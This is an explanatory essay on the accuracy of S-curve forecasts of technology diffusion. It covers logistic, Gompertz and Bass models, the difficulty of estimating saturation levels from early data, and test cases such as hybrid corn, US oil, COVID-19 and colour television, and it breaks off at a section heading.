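# How well S-curve forecasts have predicted the spread of technologies

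## What an S-curve forecast is and how it is scored

New technologies that succeed usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. A graph of adoption over time looks like a stretched letter S. To make an S-curve forecast, a forecaster fits a formula for this curve to the data so far, then extends the curve to predict the final level of adoption and when the technology will reach it.

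Benjamin Gompertz published one S-curve formula in 1825 to describe human mortality, and Pierre-François Verhulst published another in 1838 to describe population growth. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on forecasting the energy transition, traces their later use in epidemiology, marketing and the study of technology. In this literature, adoption is one user's or firm's decision to take up a technology, and diffusion is the resulting spread across a population.

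### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, made S-curves familiar to economists. It covered 0.1% of US corn acreage in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960, according to Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve to the record of each state, and of smaller districts within the states. Each curve summarized the data in three numbers: when hybrid seed arrived, how fast farmers adopted it, and the share of acreage at which its spread would stop. Griliches explained much of the variation in all three by differences in profit. Seed companies went first to the areas where corn was grown most densely, and farmers switched fastest where they stood to gain most.

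This was mostly description after the fact. Iowa had gone from 6% hybrid corn in 1935 to 90% in 1940, so Griliches could see nearly the whole curve before fitting it. The final level, or ceiling, still took some guesswork. Griliches plotted the data on special graph paper and tried different ceilings until the points fell on a straight line. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a later account for a general scientific audience, Griliches (1960) expected the South to level off at roughly 70 to 80% of acreage and warned that better hybrids or better markets would move such ceilings.

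### The logistic curve

Griliches used the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve. It follows from one equation for growth:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Here y is the level of diffusion at time t, for instance the percentage of acres under hybrid seed, and dy/dt is the speed at which that level rises. L is the saturation level, where growth stops. The growth rate k is the proportional rate at which y grows while it is still far below L. The term k·y on its own would give exponential growth. The bracket slows that growth because it is the fraction of L not yet reached, which falls from close to 1 at the start to zero at the end.

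The easiest way to solve the equation is to work with the odds, u = y/(L − y), which is the part of the market already taken divided by the part still open. Differentiating u and substituting the equation above gives du/dt = k·u. So the odds grow exponentially, at the same rate k from beginning to end, even while y itself is slowing down. Let t0 be the moment when the two parts are equal and u = 1. Then u = exp(k(t − t0)), and turning the odds back into a level gives the logistic curve:

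y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Growth stops accelerating and starts to slow at the inflection point, t0. On a logistic curve, y is half of L at t0 and is rising at a rate of kL/4 per unit of time. The curve is symmetric about this point.

The takeover time is the time a curve takes to go from 10% to 90% of its saturation level. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% and 9 to 1 at 90%, so they have to grow by a factor of 81. At rate k that takes ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k, so a technology with k = 0.4 per year takes eleven years. Griliches measured from 12% to 88% instead, where a slope of 1.00 meant four years and a slope of 0.5 meant eight.

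Because the odds grow exponentially, their logarithm plotted against time is a straight line with slope k, and a forecaster can extend that line into the future. But calculating the odds requires a value for L, and early data contain very little information about L.

### Curves with other shapes

A logistic curve cannot start from nothing, since with y = 0 there is no growth. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model without this defect in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Some buyers act independently and others imitate:

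dN/dt = (p + q·N/M)·(M − N)

N is the number of people who have bought so far, and M is the number who eventually will, which is the saturation level written with a different letter. The coefficient p covers purchases that do not depend on other buyers, such as those prompted by advertising, and q is the strength of imitation. If p = 0, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with k = q. If q = 0, the curve is not S-shaped, because sales are highest at the start and then decline.

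The Gompertz curve gives up symmetry:

y(t) = L·exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

A Gompertz curve has its inflection point at about 37% of L, and nearly three quarters of its takeover time comes after that point. Its k is not comparable with the logistic k. Its proportional growth rate falls from the start.

The Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists first used for the growth of fish and other animals, has an extra parameter β for the degree of asymmetry:

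y(t) = L / (1 + β·exp(−βk(t − t0)))^(1/β)

With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. The inflection point is below half of L when β is less than 1 and above half when β is greater than 1. As β shrinks towards zero with the product βk held fixed, the curve becomes the Gompertz. (Wagenvoort omits the β in front of the exponential, which changes t0 but not the shape.) The extra parameter has to be estimated from a few early points, and a curve flexible enough to fit the noise in those points will extrapolate the noise too. Forecasters still have to choose a shape, because logistic and Gompertz curves can fit the same early history about equally well and then diverge. Hindcasts across many technologies offer some guidance.

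### Why different causes produce the same S

Griliches chose the logistic because it fitted the data and was easy to work with. As David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, the 1957 article had no theory of why adoption should follow a logistic curve. Edwin Mansfield supplied one in 1961, borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which people adopt a technology once they hear about it from someone who has it. If a share P of the population has adopted and people meet at random, the chance that a meeting is between an adopter and a non-adopter is proportional to P(1 − P). Adoption therefore grows at a rate proportional to P(1 − P), which is the logistic equation.

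David's own work showed that an S-curve can arise without contagion, when everyone is fully informed but buyers differ. The mechanical reaper saved harvest labour in the American Midwest before the Civil War, but it was a large fixed expense, so it paid only on farms with enough acres of grain. This break-even acreage fell as the machine improved and its cost relative to labour changed. If a few farms are very large, many are middling and a few are tiny, a steadily falling threshold brings in a few buyers, then many, then a few. The result is exactly a logistic curve if farm sizes follow a bell-like distribution called the log-logistic and the threshold falls by a constant percentage each year. The curve's k is the rate at which the threshold falls multiplied by a measure of how tightly farm sizes cluster. The curve requires both varied farm sizes and a falling threshold, because identical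 farms would all buy on the same day and a fixed threshold would bring in no new buyers.

The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls the contagion account the epidemic model and the account based on differences among buyers the probit model. In practice, the two processes occur together. Stokey (2021) describes how early adoption by some users makes later adoption easier for a wider group, as the technology improves and the cost of adopting it falls.

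Even for hybrid corn, the reasons for adoption remain in dispute. Sutch re-examined the Iowa field trials and argues that hybrid seed had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. On this account, the first adopters responded to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it, and later adopters switched because one hybrid did well in the droughts of 1934 and 1936.

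All these explanations are compatible with the same curve, so a close fit to past data does not show which one is at work. This should worry a forecaster, because they imply different ways for the growth to end. Growth by word of mouth continues until there is no one left to persuade. Adoption driven by falling cost stalls when the cost stops falling, and a government campaign may end when the government changes.

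### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen, preferably stated with probabilities. A projection is what follows from stated assumptions. A scenario is a consistent story about the future built from projections, with no probability attached. Wagenvoort's thesis takes these distinctions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but uses "forecast" only for forecasts with probabilities. The International Energy Agency publishes scenarios in this sense.

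Whether a document is a forecast or a projection affects how its errors should be interpreted. If a projection assumed that subsidies would end and they continued, the resulting error is no evidence against the rest of the model. But policymakers use projections to plan, so it is fair to compare them with what happened, as long as the comparison makes clear what each projection was meant to do.

Lists of famous forecasting failures tend to mix errors that have little in common. Some are errors of fitted S-curves, and these count against the method. For example, one well-known application of logistic curves to energy predicted that oil's share of British primary energy would be near zero by 2000. According to Wagenvoort, it was still almost 30%.

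Errors in official outlooks that contained no S-curve do not show how well a fitted curve would have done. Many of these outlooks come from large models of the energy system that calculate a mix of technologies from assumed costs and limits. In some studies of wind and solar, those assumptions include a minimum cost or a cap on the speed of growth. When such an outlook turns out too low, the cause may be the assumptions or another part of the model.

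Some visionaries announce a revolution and perhaps sketch an S-curve with dates picked by hand. In 1925, when nobody was selling modern hybrid seed, Wallace promised in a farm paper that a revolution in corn would come within 10 or 15 years. It did, at least in Iowa. But Wallace drew no curve and estimated nothing from data, so the success is evidence of Wallace's judgement (and perhaps influence, given the later campaign), not of how well S-curves predict. Visionaries' failed predictions aren't evidence against S-curves either.

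### How to score a forecast

An S-curve forecast should be judged by its error on data later than those used to fit the curve. The most common mistake is to judge it by how well the curve fits the earlier data. Almost any S-shaped record will lie close to some S-shaped formula, and Wagenvoort warns that a curve can have a high R-squared, the usual measure of fit, and still extrapolate very poorly.

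There are two ways to measure a forecast's accuracy. In a hindcast, or backtest, the analyst cuts the record off at some past date, fits the curve to the earlier data and compares its forecast with what followed. Repeating this from many cut-off dates gives a large number of tests with little extra work. But the analyst already knows how things turned out when choosing the formula, and a collection of completed S-curves leaves out every technology that never took off. A forecast published in advance avoids the first problem, but such forecasts are scarce, and people remember the spectacular ones. Bass's article had both kinds of evidence. It used historical data to predict when sales had peaked, with good results, and made a long-range forecast for colour television that readers could check only by waiting.

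The simplest measure of error is percentage error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. It weights overestimates more heavily than underestimates, since a forecast ten times too high is off by 900% and one ten times too low by only 90%. Analysts therefore often compare the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, so that both errors count equally, and report the median so that a few very large errors do not dominate. Percentage error also depends heavily on where a technology is on its curve. If k is 0.4 per year, a forecast with exactly the right shape that runs three years late understates the level by about 70% in the early phase and by almost nothing near saturation.

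Forecasts that give probabilities should also be tested for calibration, which means that 90% intervals should contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Experts' intervals usually contain it much less often. A single case cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Wagenvoort cites a forecast by Wilson and colleagues that gave a 70% chance of coal falling below 5% of British electricity by 2025, on condition that the government kept its minimum carbon price. Coal was under 2% by 2020. That result supports the forecast, but it would also have supported a forecast of 95%, and it takes dozens of forecasts to tell which forecaster is better calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but useless if the intervals are so wide that they exclude nothing.

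An S-curve forecast's error should be compared with the errors of simple baselines. Two such baselines are that the level will not change and that it will keep growing at its current percentage rate. Suppose a technology is on a logistic curve with k = 0.4 per year and has reached 10% of its saturation level. Five years later it will be at 45%, so the no-change forecast is 78% too low and the constant-growth forecast is only 34% too high. After ten years it will be at 86%, and the constant-growth forecast is more than four times the true figure. An S-curve therefore has little room to beat constant growth early on. Its advantage comes later, from predicting the slowdown, if it places the slowdown correctly. Simple methods are respectable competitors in any case. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of the field, describe them as robust and less prone to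 overfitting than complex ones.

### Why the unit counts

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what y measures. If the number of households owning a product follows a logistic curve, annual sales to first-time buyers peak at t0 and then fall, even though ownership is still rising. Replacement purchases can keep total sales high long after nearly every household owns the product. An S-curve fitted to annual sales makes a different forecast from one fitted to the installed stock, because when sales level off, the stock keeps growing until as many units are retired each year as are sold.

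One difficulty with shares is that the share of people using a technology can differ from its share of total use. Griliches showed that almost no Iowa farmers planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so the percentage of farmers who had tried it was well above the percentage of corn acres planted with it. A share also cannot exceed 100%, whereas a quantity such as bushels or kilowatt-hours can keep rising as the market grows.

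Geography has a similar effect. Iowa's slope of about 1 implies a takeover time of a little over four years, but some parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10% until after 1948. David observes that the national curve is far more drawn out than those of the individual states, simply because the states started at different times. A forecaster who applied Iowa's k to the whole country would have predicted that the United States would complete the changeover many years too soon.

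## The saturation level, and why early data do not reveal it

With a few years of data on a new technology, a forecaster can usually estimate its growth rate fairly well and its saturation level hardly at all. Dividing the logistic equation by y shows why:

(1/y)·dy/dt = k − (k/L)·y

The left side is the proportional growth rate, which the forecaster can calculate from the data. Plotted against y, it is a straight line that starts at k and falls to zero at y = L. Early observations all lie at the far left of this graph, so they show where the line starts, which is k. But finding L means extending the line to the horizontal axis, and a tiny error in the slope moves the crossing point a long way. When a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling, the ceiling has lowered its growth rate by only a twentieth, say from 40% a year to 38%. A recession or a new subsidy can easily change the growth rate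 by more than that.

### Two curves with the same beginning

Suppose curve A has L = 100 and k = 0.40, curve B has L = 20 and k = 0.43, and both start at 0.5.

| Year | Curve A (L = 100) | Curve B (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 13.1 |
| 15 | 67.0 | 18.8 |

The curves stay within about 4% of each other for the first five years. B grows slightly faster at first (52% in the first year, compared with 49% for A) but slows sooner (44% in the fifth year, compared with 47% for A), and the two effects nearly cancel. A forecaster with five years of figures could tell which curve a technology was on only if the figures were accurate to within a percent or two. Ten years later, A is at 67 and still growing, while B has nearly stopped at 19.

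The values of the growth rate k differ by less than 8%, which is enough to offset a fivefold difference in the saturation level L. A fit to early data can therefore get k nearly right while L is wrong by a factor of five.

### Why perfect data might not help

If the data had no errors at all, a forecaster could still tell A from B, because three exact points determine a logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that this works only if the curve really is logistic. The braking term in the logistic equation, 1 − y/L, takes effect from the very beginning, so even the earliest data contain a faint trace of the ceiling. Other S-curves brake later. Sandberg and colleagues give this family as an example:

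dy/dt = k·min(1, 2 − 2y/L)·y

The "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. While y is below L/2, the smaller number is 1, and growth is purely exponential. Above L/2, the second number is smaller, and growth slows to zero at L. Curves with the same k and the same starting point follow the same path until the one with the lowest ceiling reaches half that ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. These are identical below 0.25, so even infinitely many perfect measurements in that range could not distinguish them.

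Growth in a real market would not slow so abruptly, and Sandberg and colleagues offer the formula only as a crude approximation. But the underlying problem is realistic, because the first buyers of a technology are often enthusiasts, whose behaviour may not predict everyone else's. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%. Two quite different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation gave the same infection curve for 18 days, after which the curves diverged strongly. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to those 18 days will get a definite ceiling, but it will come from the choice of formula.

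If the curve is logistic and the data are noisy, the ceiling does affect the early data, but by less than the noise does. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) includes a test on artificial logistic data from the early and middle part of the curve, and finds an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. The same data give better estimates of the growth rate and starting level than an equal number of points spread over the whole curve. Similarly, Sandberg and colleagues report that data from before the inflection point are informative about the growth rate but nearly useless for estimating the ceiling, and that the reverse is true after it.

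Fits to early data also tend to put the inflection point close to the present. For a logistic curve, this puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. In another of the simulated epidemics, the estimated inflection point kept moving later as new data came in, until the real one arrived around day 20. A forecaster who refits such a curve every year may predict each time that growth is about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, although this depends on how the slowdown sets in.

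### How large the errors are

Marketing researchers encountered this problem with the Bass model. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noted that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation. They refitted the model to twelve innovations, using progressively more data. On average, each 10% increase in observed adopters came with an increase of about 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10% in the coefficient of imitation.

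To check whether the estimates drifted because the Bass model was wrong for those products, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the model itself. The estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the coefficient of imitation 30% too high. Growing populations and differences among buyers could add to the drift in real data. But when Van den Bulte and Lilien tested a more flexible model that allowed for such things on six innovations, the drift got worse.

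Wagenvoort measured the bias at much earlier stages of the curve. The main simulations used a logistic curve with k = 0.3 per year and moderate noise. Each of 10,000 runs supplied 50 annual observations ending at a chosen point on the curve, and Wagenvoort estimated the ceiling in two ways. The first was to try many ceilings and keep the one that made the logarithm of the odds closest to a straight line, much as Griliches did on graph paper. The second was non-linear least squares, a standard method that fits the curve directly to the levels. It assumes that errors have the same absolute size throughout, but early in these simulations they grew with the level.

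When the data ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the first method's median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 times the true value, and the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times. The second method's median was about 0.7 times the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times. Estimates of k stayed close to the true value when the method suited the noise. The ceiling estimates stayed biased until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve.

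These errors take time to show up in a forecast. At 5% of the ceiling, the true inflection point was ten years away, and the first method's median estimate put it seven years away. The forecast stayed close to the true path until about 20% of the ceiling, then fell below it. Wagenvoort sees this as a statistical explanation for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

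Ceilings estimated by fitting S-curves are unstable, most often too low but sometimes far too high. With non-linear least squares, Wagenvoort's median forecast was too low, but the average forecast was far too high because a few runs produced enormous ceilings. The direction of the error can also depend on the shape of the true curve. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, found that when adoption had a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling fell as more data came in. With the opposite skew it rose, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found.

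### How long a forecaster has to wait

The 30 to 40% threshold depends on the amount of noise in the simulations. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) worked out a limit for a much more favourable case. Their forecaster knows that the Bass model is correct and knows all its parameters except the saturation level, and the only noise is the random timing of individual adoptions.

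Let M be the eventual number of adopters and n the number so far. The ceiling has slowed growth by a fraction n/M, and the information about M in the timing of the next adoption is proportional to the square of that fraction. Summing this information over the first n adoptions gives a lower bound of about 3M²/n³ on the mean squared relative error of any unbiased estimate of M, while n is small compared with M. Such an estimate is therefore nearly worthless until n is of the order of M^(2/3).

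For a product that will end up with a million users, M^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the total. If adoption spreads mainly by imitation from a single first user, reaching 10,000 users takes about two-thirds as long as reaching a million. Baek and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to wait until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions to estimate the saturation level. The wait is shorter if many people adopt without influence from others.

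Real forecasters should expect to wait longer than this. The random timing of individual purchases averages out in a large population, but the effects of a recession or a change in subsidies don't, because they hit many buyers at once. Forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate and guess the shape of the curve.

### Error margins that depend on the answer

Some forecasters publish margins of error for their ceilings. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data and drew up tables that show the uncertainty for a given level of noise in the data and share of the curve observed so far. Modis (2007) writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that if the data cover half the curve and have errors of about 10%, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20%, with 95% confidence.

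Modis, a consultant who had by then been fitting logistic curves for 22 years, also warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. Modis suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even with this precaution, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that this was within the expected error. That is true, but one forecast is weak evidence that a 95% interval is accurate.

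A more basic weakness of the tables is that the forecaster has to know what share of the curve the data cover, which requires knowing the ceiling. In year 5 of the two-curve example, a level of 3.6 is 18% of the way up curve B but less than 4% of the way up curve A. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the data appear to cover more of the curve than they do, and the margin of error comes out too small. The tables also assume that growth will follow one logistic curve to the end.

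### A correction for the bias

Wagenvoort proposes a way to correct low ceiling estimates. It relies on early data giving decent estimates of the growth rate and the noise.

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data in the usual way.
2. Simulate many artificial technologies with the estimated growth rate and noise but a ceiling chosen in advance. Cut off their data at different stages, fit curves to them, and record how far the estimated ceilings fall short on average at each stage.
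3. Find the stage that matches the real data by comparing how far ahead of the last observation the fits place the inflection point.
4. Divide the original ceiling by the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at that stage, then re-estimate the other parameters. If the simulated fits found only 0.4 of the true ceiling, for example, this multiplies the estimate by 2.5.

In simulations with data up to 5% of the ceiling, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4 to about 1 times the true value. The middle half of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value, so substantial errors in either direction were still common.

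The correction requires the noise in the log odds to be the same size at every stage. Otherwise the simulations would have to start from the true ceiling, which is what the forecaster is trying to find. It also requires good estimates of k and of the noise, and the technology must stay on one logistic curve without sudden breaks. Real data may not meet these conditions. The successful simulations had a noise level of 0.1, but Wagenvoort estimates about 0.5 for solar capacity and about 0.4 for electric vehicles, which also have only 15 annual observations. Wagenvoort calls the corrected projections for both exploratory, which seems right. The simulations are good evidence that ceilings estimated early are biased, but they don't show that anyone can reliably remove the bias from a real forecast.

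### Oil peaks

Oil should be an easy case, because the amount in the ground is finite. If cumulative production follows a logistic curve, annual production rises and falls in a bell shape, peaking at the logistic curve's inflection point. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert used this idea to predict that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000.

US oil production did peak in 1970. World production kept rising past 2000, and Sandberg and colleagues describe repeated later predictions that its peak was imminent. Not all of these came from fitted S-curves, so their failure can't be blamed entirely on the method. But early fits tend to produce this kind of error, in which the peak always appears to be just ahead.

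The American success did not last either. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) fitted a curve to cumulative US oil production up to 2008. Annual production had followed the bell shape closely, and the curve was 80% complete, far past the point at which the simulations suggest that a ceiling can be trusted. Then hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, made it profitable to extract oil from shale, and production rose sharply. By the end of 2015, fracking was producing more oil than the older methods. It had raised the ceiling for US oil as a whole, although the early data had not been misleading about the ceiling for conventional oil.

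Modis compares fracking to a mutation and gives it a separate logistic curve. Without shale oil, production by the older methods fits its own curve very well. This is reasonable as history, but a forecaster in 2008 had no second curve to add. Modis then forecast fracking production from data up to April 2018, when its curve appeared to be 30% complete. The estimated ceiling had a margin of error of 30% at 95% confidence, and the predicted peak was in early 2021. Together with conventional oil, this implied that US production would fall from about 4,100 million barrels in 2020 to 2,900 million in 2025. Actual production reached a record of about 4,800 million barrels in 2024.

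### COVID-19

In early 2020 many people fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 case counts. The fits worked well for outbreaks that were nearly over. *Weather-inspired ensemble-based probabilistic prediction of COVID-19* (2020) reports a curve for China with a ceiling of 68,790 cases, when the count on 7 March was 68,482. A fit to the first 25 days was almost as good, but the curve had already begun to bend on day 18. The paper concludes that forecasters should not try to predict the ceiling until growth has clearly stopped being exponential.

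Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, made forecasts before or near the point where growth starts to slow. They knew that early fits were unreliable, so they flagged any forecast whose estimated ceiling was more than three times the current number of cases. But early fits tend to give a ceiling of about twice the current number, so a badly biased forecast can pass this test. In 2021, Sandberg and colleagues found that the paper had greatly underestimated the final counts.

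In July 2020, Wang and colleagues published a more elaborate forecast, in which infections would peak worldwide in late October and total 14.12 million. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many cases.

The pandemic is an imperfect test of curve fitting, however. It came in several waves, so even a correct ceiling for the first wave would have been far too low for the whole pandemic. Governments also changed how the disease spread, sometimes in response to forecasts. A forecast that leads people to prevent the outcome it predicts is useful even though it turns out wrong.

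Seasonal flu is a better test because each season ends. Baek and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to US records of doctor visits for flu-like illness and tried to predict the largest number of people who would be ill at once. About half of the forecasts made two-thirds of the way to the peak were wrong by more than 50%, as were about 40% of those made at the peak.

### When the ceiling comes from outside

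Baek and colleagues then repeated the flu test, this time giving the model the effective size of the population, which sets the scale of the epidemic, and leaving it to estimate the rate of transmission. Nearly 90% of the forecasts made two-thirds of the way to the peak were now within 50% of the outcome. No forecaster could have had the population figures at the time, because they came from fits to the complete season. But the test shows how much of the error came from not knowing them.

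The best reply to pessimism about S-curves is that L can sometimes be found without using early sales data. A company selling a household appliance, for example, can look up the number of households to find the size of its market. Once L is fixed, the log odds follow a straight line with only two unknowns. In the two-curve example, suppose a forecaster knows that L is 100 but has a figure for year 5 that is 10% off. A line through the first and last points gives a forecast for year 15 of 73 if the figure is too high or 59 if it is too low, compared with a true value of 67. Without knowing L, the forecaster could not rule out a value of 19.

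Knowing the growth rate in advance, perhaps from a similar product, can also improve estimates of the ceiling. In 500 trials, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling from five noisy points in the first half of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test made accurate estimates easier by assuming from the start that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

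Forecasters can also estimate the saturation level from places where the spread is further along. For COVID-19, Baek and colleagues estimated the effective population in American regions where new infections had already peaked, then used those estimates to set the figure for similar regions that had not yet peaked. Well before the end of the test period, this gave much better forecasts than fitting each region separately. The method depends on choosing regions that are similar.

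Often, though, the outside figure is only an upper bound. Every household could own a dishwasher, but many never will. If the true ceiling is 60% of households and the forecaster assumes 100%, the forecast will go wrong just as growth levels off. Epidemic forecasters face the same difficulty. A disease can't infect more people than there are, but health authorities record only some of the infections, and early in an outbreak nobody knows what fraction. The size of the population is then a poor guide to how many cases will eventually be recorded.

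Many quantities have no obvious upper bound. The amount of electricity the world gets from solar panels depends on their cost and on total demand for electricity, both of which change as the technology spreads. Hansen and colleagues estimated a ceiling for solar power that turned out to be much too low. People who fit S-curves to AI progress face the same difficulty when their measure of capability has no fixed maximum.

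An assumed ceiling can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Fixing L narrows the range of forecasts even if the value is wrong, and early data cannot reveal the error. In the example, ceilings of 20 and 100 fit the first five years about equally well. It is safer to try several ceilings and see how far ahead the forecasts agree. The two curves in the example are only about 10% apart in year 7, but by year 15 one is more than three times as high as the other.

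## The shape of the curve, tested across many technologies

Forecasters can rarely tell the saturation level from early data, so an S-curve forecast depends heavily on the formula they choose for the curve, and perhaps on their knowledge of how other technologies spread. Researchers have tested these choices by making the same kind of forecast for many technologies and comparing the errors.

### Colour television

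*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* contains hindcasts for eleven products and one real forecast, for colour television. Bass expected annual US sales to peak in 1968 at about 6.7 million sets. The industry was more optimistic. In November 1966 an analysis for investors, *The Color Television Industry*, projected sales of 6.5 to 7.0 million for 1967, with room for further growth. According to Time's *Color TV*, manufacturers expected to sell more than 7 million that year, until a slump made them cut their estimates by a million.

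Sales levelled off at about 6 million a year in 1968 and 1969, then dipped, but they soon recovered and reached about 10 million in 1973. Bass correctly predicted a pause that surprised the industry, though his forecast was wrong if "peak" means the highest sales ever. But the Bass model covers only first purchases, and some of the later sales were replacements or second sets, so total sales aren't enough to judge the forecast.

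### Which formula forecasts best

Later researchers compared different formulas. In 1993 Young fitted nine growth curves to varied historical series and concluded that the right choice of curve depended on the characteristics of the data. In 1995 Meade and Islam compared 17 curves on telephone data and found that simple ones such as the logistic and the Gompertz performed well compared with more complicated ones.

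In *Technological forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) sorted 29 candidate formulas into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then tried to pick the right formula by how well it fit past data and how stable its estimates were. On simulated data, they could identify a suitable class more easily than the best single formula. Averaging the forecasts of several formulas tended to work better than relying on one.

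*Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation* (Meade and Islam, 2006) reviewed 25 years of research on the subject. Twenty years later, Wagenvoort still found no agreement on which curve to use, and cited Meade and Islam for the conclusion that a curve's symmetry matters more than its exact formula. Curves that match the same early data can diverge later, so a good fit is not enough to choose between them.

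MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, tested the logistic, Gompertz, Bass and log-logistic curves on 25 technologies in decline. The logistic and the Bass were the best of the four, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three observations matched or beat them. So did the pooled guesses of a panel of managers, at least when MacRae showed them the data in a table rather than a graph.

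### S-curves against a standard statistical method

*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA, a common method that predicts a series from its own recent values and forecasting errors. The data were the monthly numbers of papers posted to the arXiv repository in 148 fields, from machine learning to mathematical physics. These numbers measure research activity, not adoption, and many of the fields are not technologies. For each field, the researchers fitted both methods to the first third of the record and forecast the next three years, then did the same with the first two-thirds.

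The median error was about the same for both methods, at 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA. But the mean error was 985% for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA, because a few of the S-curve forecasts were far too high. The gap in mean error was widest in a small group of fields that the researchers had set aside for testing. When forecasts for these fields used only the first third of the record, the mean error was 5,876% for S-curves and 60% for ARIMA, though the median error was still lower for S-curves, at 43% compared with 52%.

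The worst forecasts were for fields that had not yet had a growth spurt. An S-curve has to include one, and the fitting program could match a flat record most closely by starting the spurt at the very end of the data. These forecasts therefore predicted too much growth, whereas the usual error for technologies already growing fast is the opposite, because early fits tend to put the ceiling too low.

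Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over S-curves. Their results support this for young fields, since a forecaster can't tell in advance which S-curve forecast will be absurd. The case is weaker for established fields, because with two-thirds of the record, S-curves had a mean error of 35% in the same small group, compared with 50% for ARIMA.

### A database of 120 completed S-curves

Chapter 4 of Wagenvoort's thesis, written with François Lafond, Joel Dyer and J. Doyne Farmer, tests S-curves on a much larger set of mature technologies than earlier studies had used. The four researchers collected 1,362 time series and kept 120. To be kept, a series needed at least ten observations, including five below 35% of its estimated ceiling, and had to have passed 80% of that ceiling. They cut off any later decline and kept one series per technology. They also removed 34 series that were erratic,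 showed no clear levelling off or did not measure a technology, and one that closely duplicated another.

The surviving series begin with European monasteries in the twelfth century and include canals, tractors, dishwashers, kidney transplants and internet access. Some are only loosely related to adoption, such as American salt production, South Korea's gold reserves and the speed of marine engines.

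The researchers then rescaled the series to the same ceiling, initial growth rate and timing. Most fell close to a single Bertalanffy-Richards curve with β = 2/3, which explained 93% of the variation. This curve is slightly asymmetric, with its inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling.

The 93% figure depends on hindsight, because the rescaling uses a ceiling estimated from the whole record. It is also weak evidence for this curve over others, since the logistic and Gompertz curves fitted the individual series about as well or only slightly worse, as did a Bertalanffy-Richards curve with a separate β for each technology.

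The evidence for 2/3 is mixed. When the researchers estimated β separately for each technology, the median was 1.28, which puts the inflection point at about 53% of the ceiling, past halfway rather than before it. Because estimates from short, noisy series are unreliable, the researchers also simulated technologies that all had a true β of 2/3. The median estimate was 0.72, so estimation error of this kind does not explain the 1.28. But 2/3 gave the best match once they set aside the highest estimates, and a β of about 0.35 best reproduced the fall in growth rates as technologies matured. Wagenvoort calls 2/3 a "pragmatic compromise".

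Forecasts were only slightly worse with β at 0.5 or 1, but clearly worse at 1/3 or 1.5. This is better evidence for a roughly symmetric curve than for any exact value of β. Estimating β separately for each technology gave similar point forecasts but less reliable intervals.

A forecaster also can't identify the right curve for individual technologies from their average. Another simulation combined 120 technologies that followed Bertalanffy-Richards curves with different growth rates and starting dates. Their pooled growth rate fell from the beginning, as on a Gompertz curve, although each technology started out growing exponentially. Someone who chose a curve from the pooled data would expect individual technologies to slow down earlier than they do.

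### How the pooled forecasts work

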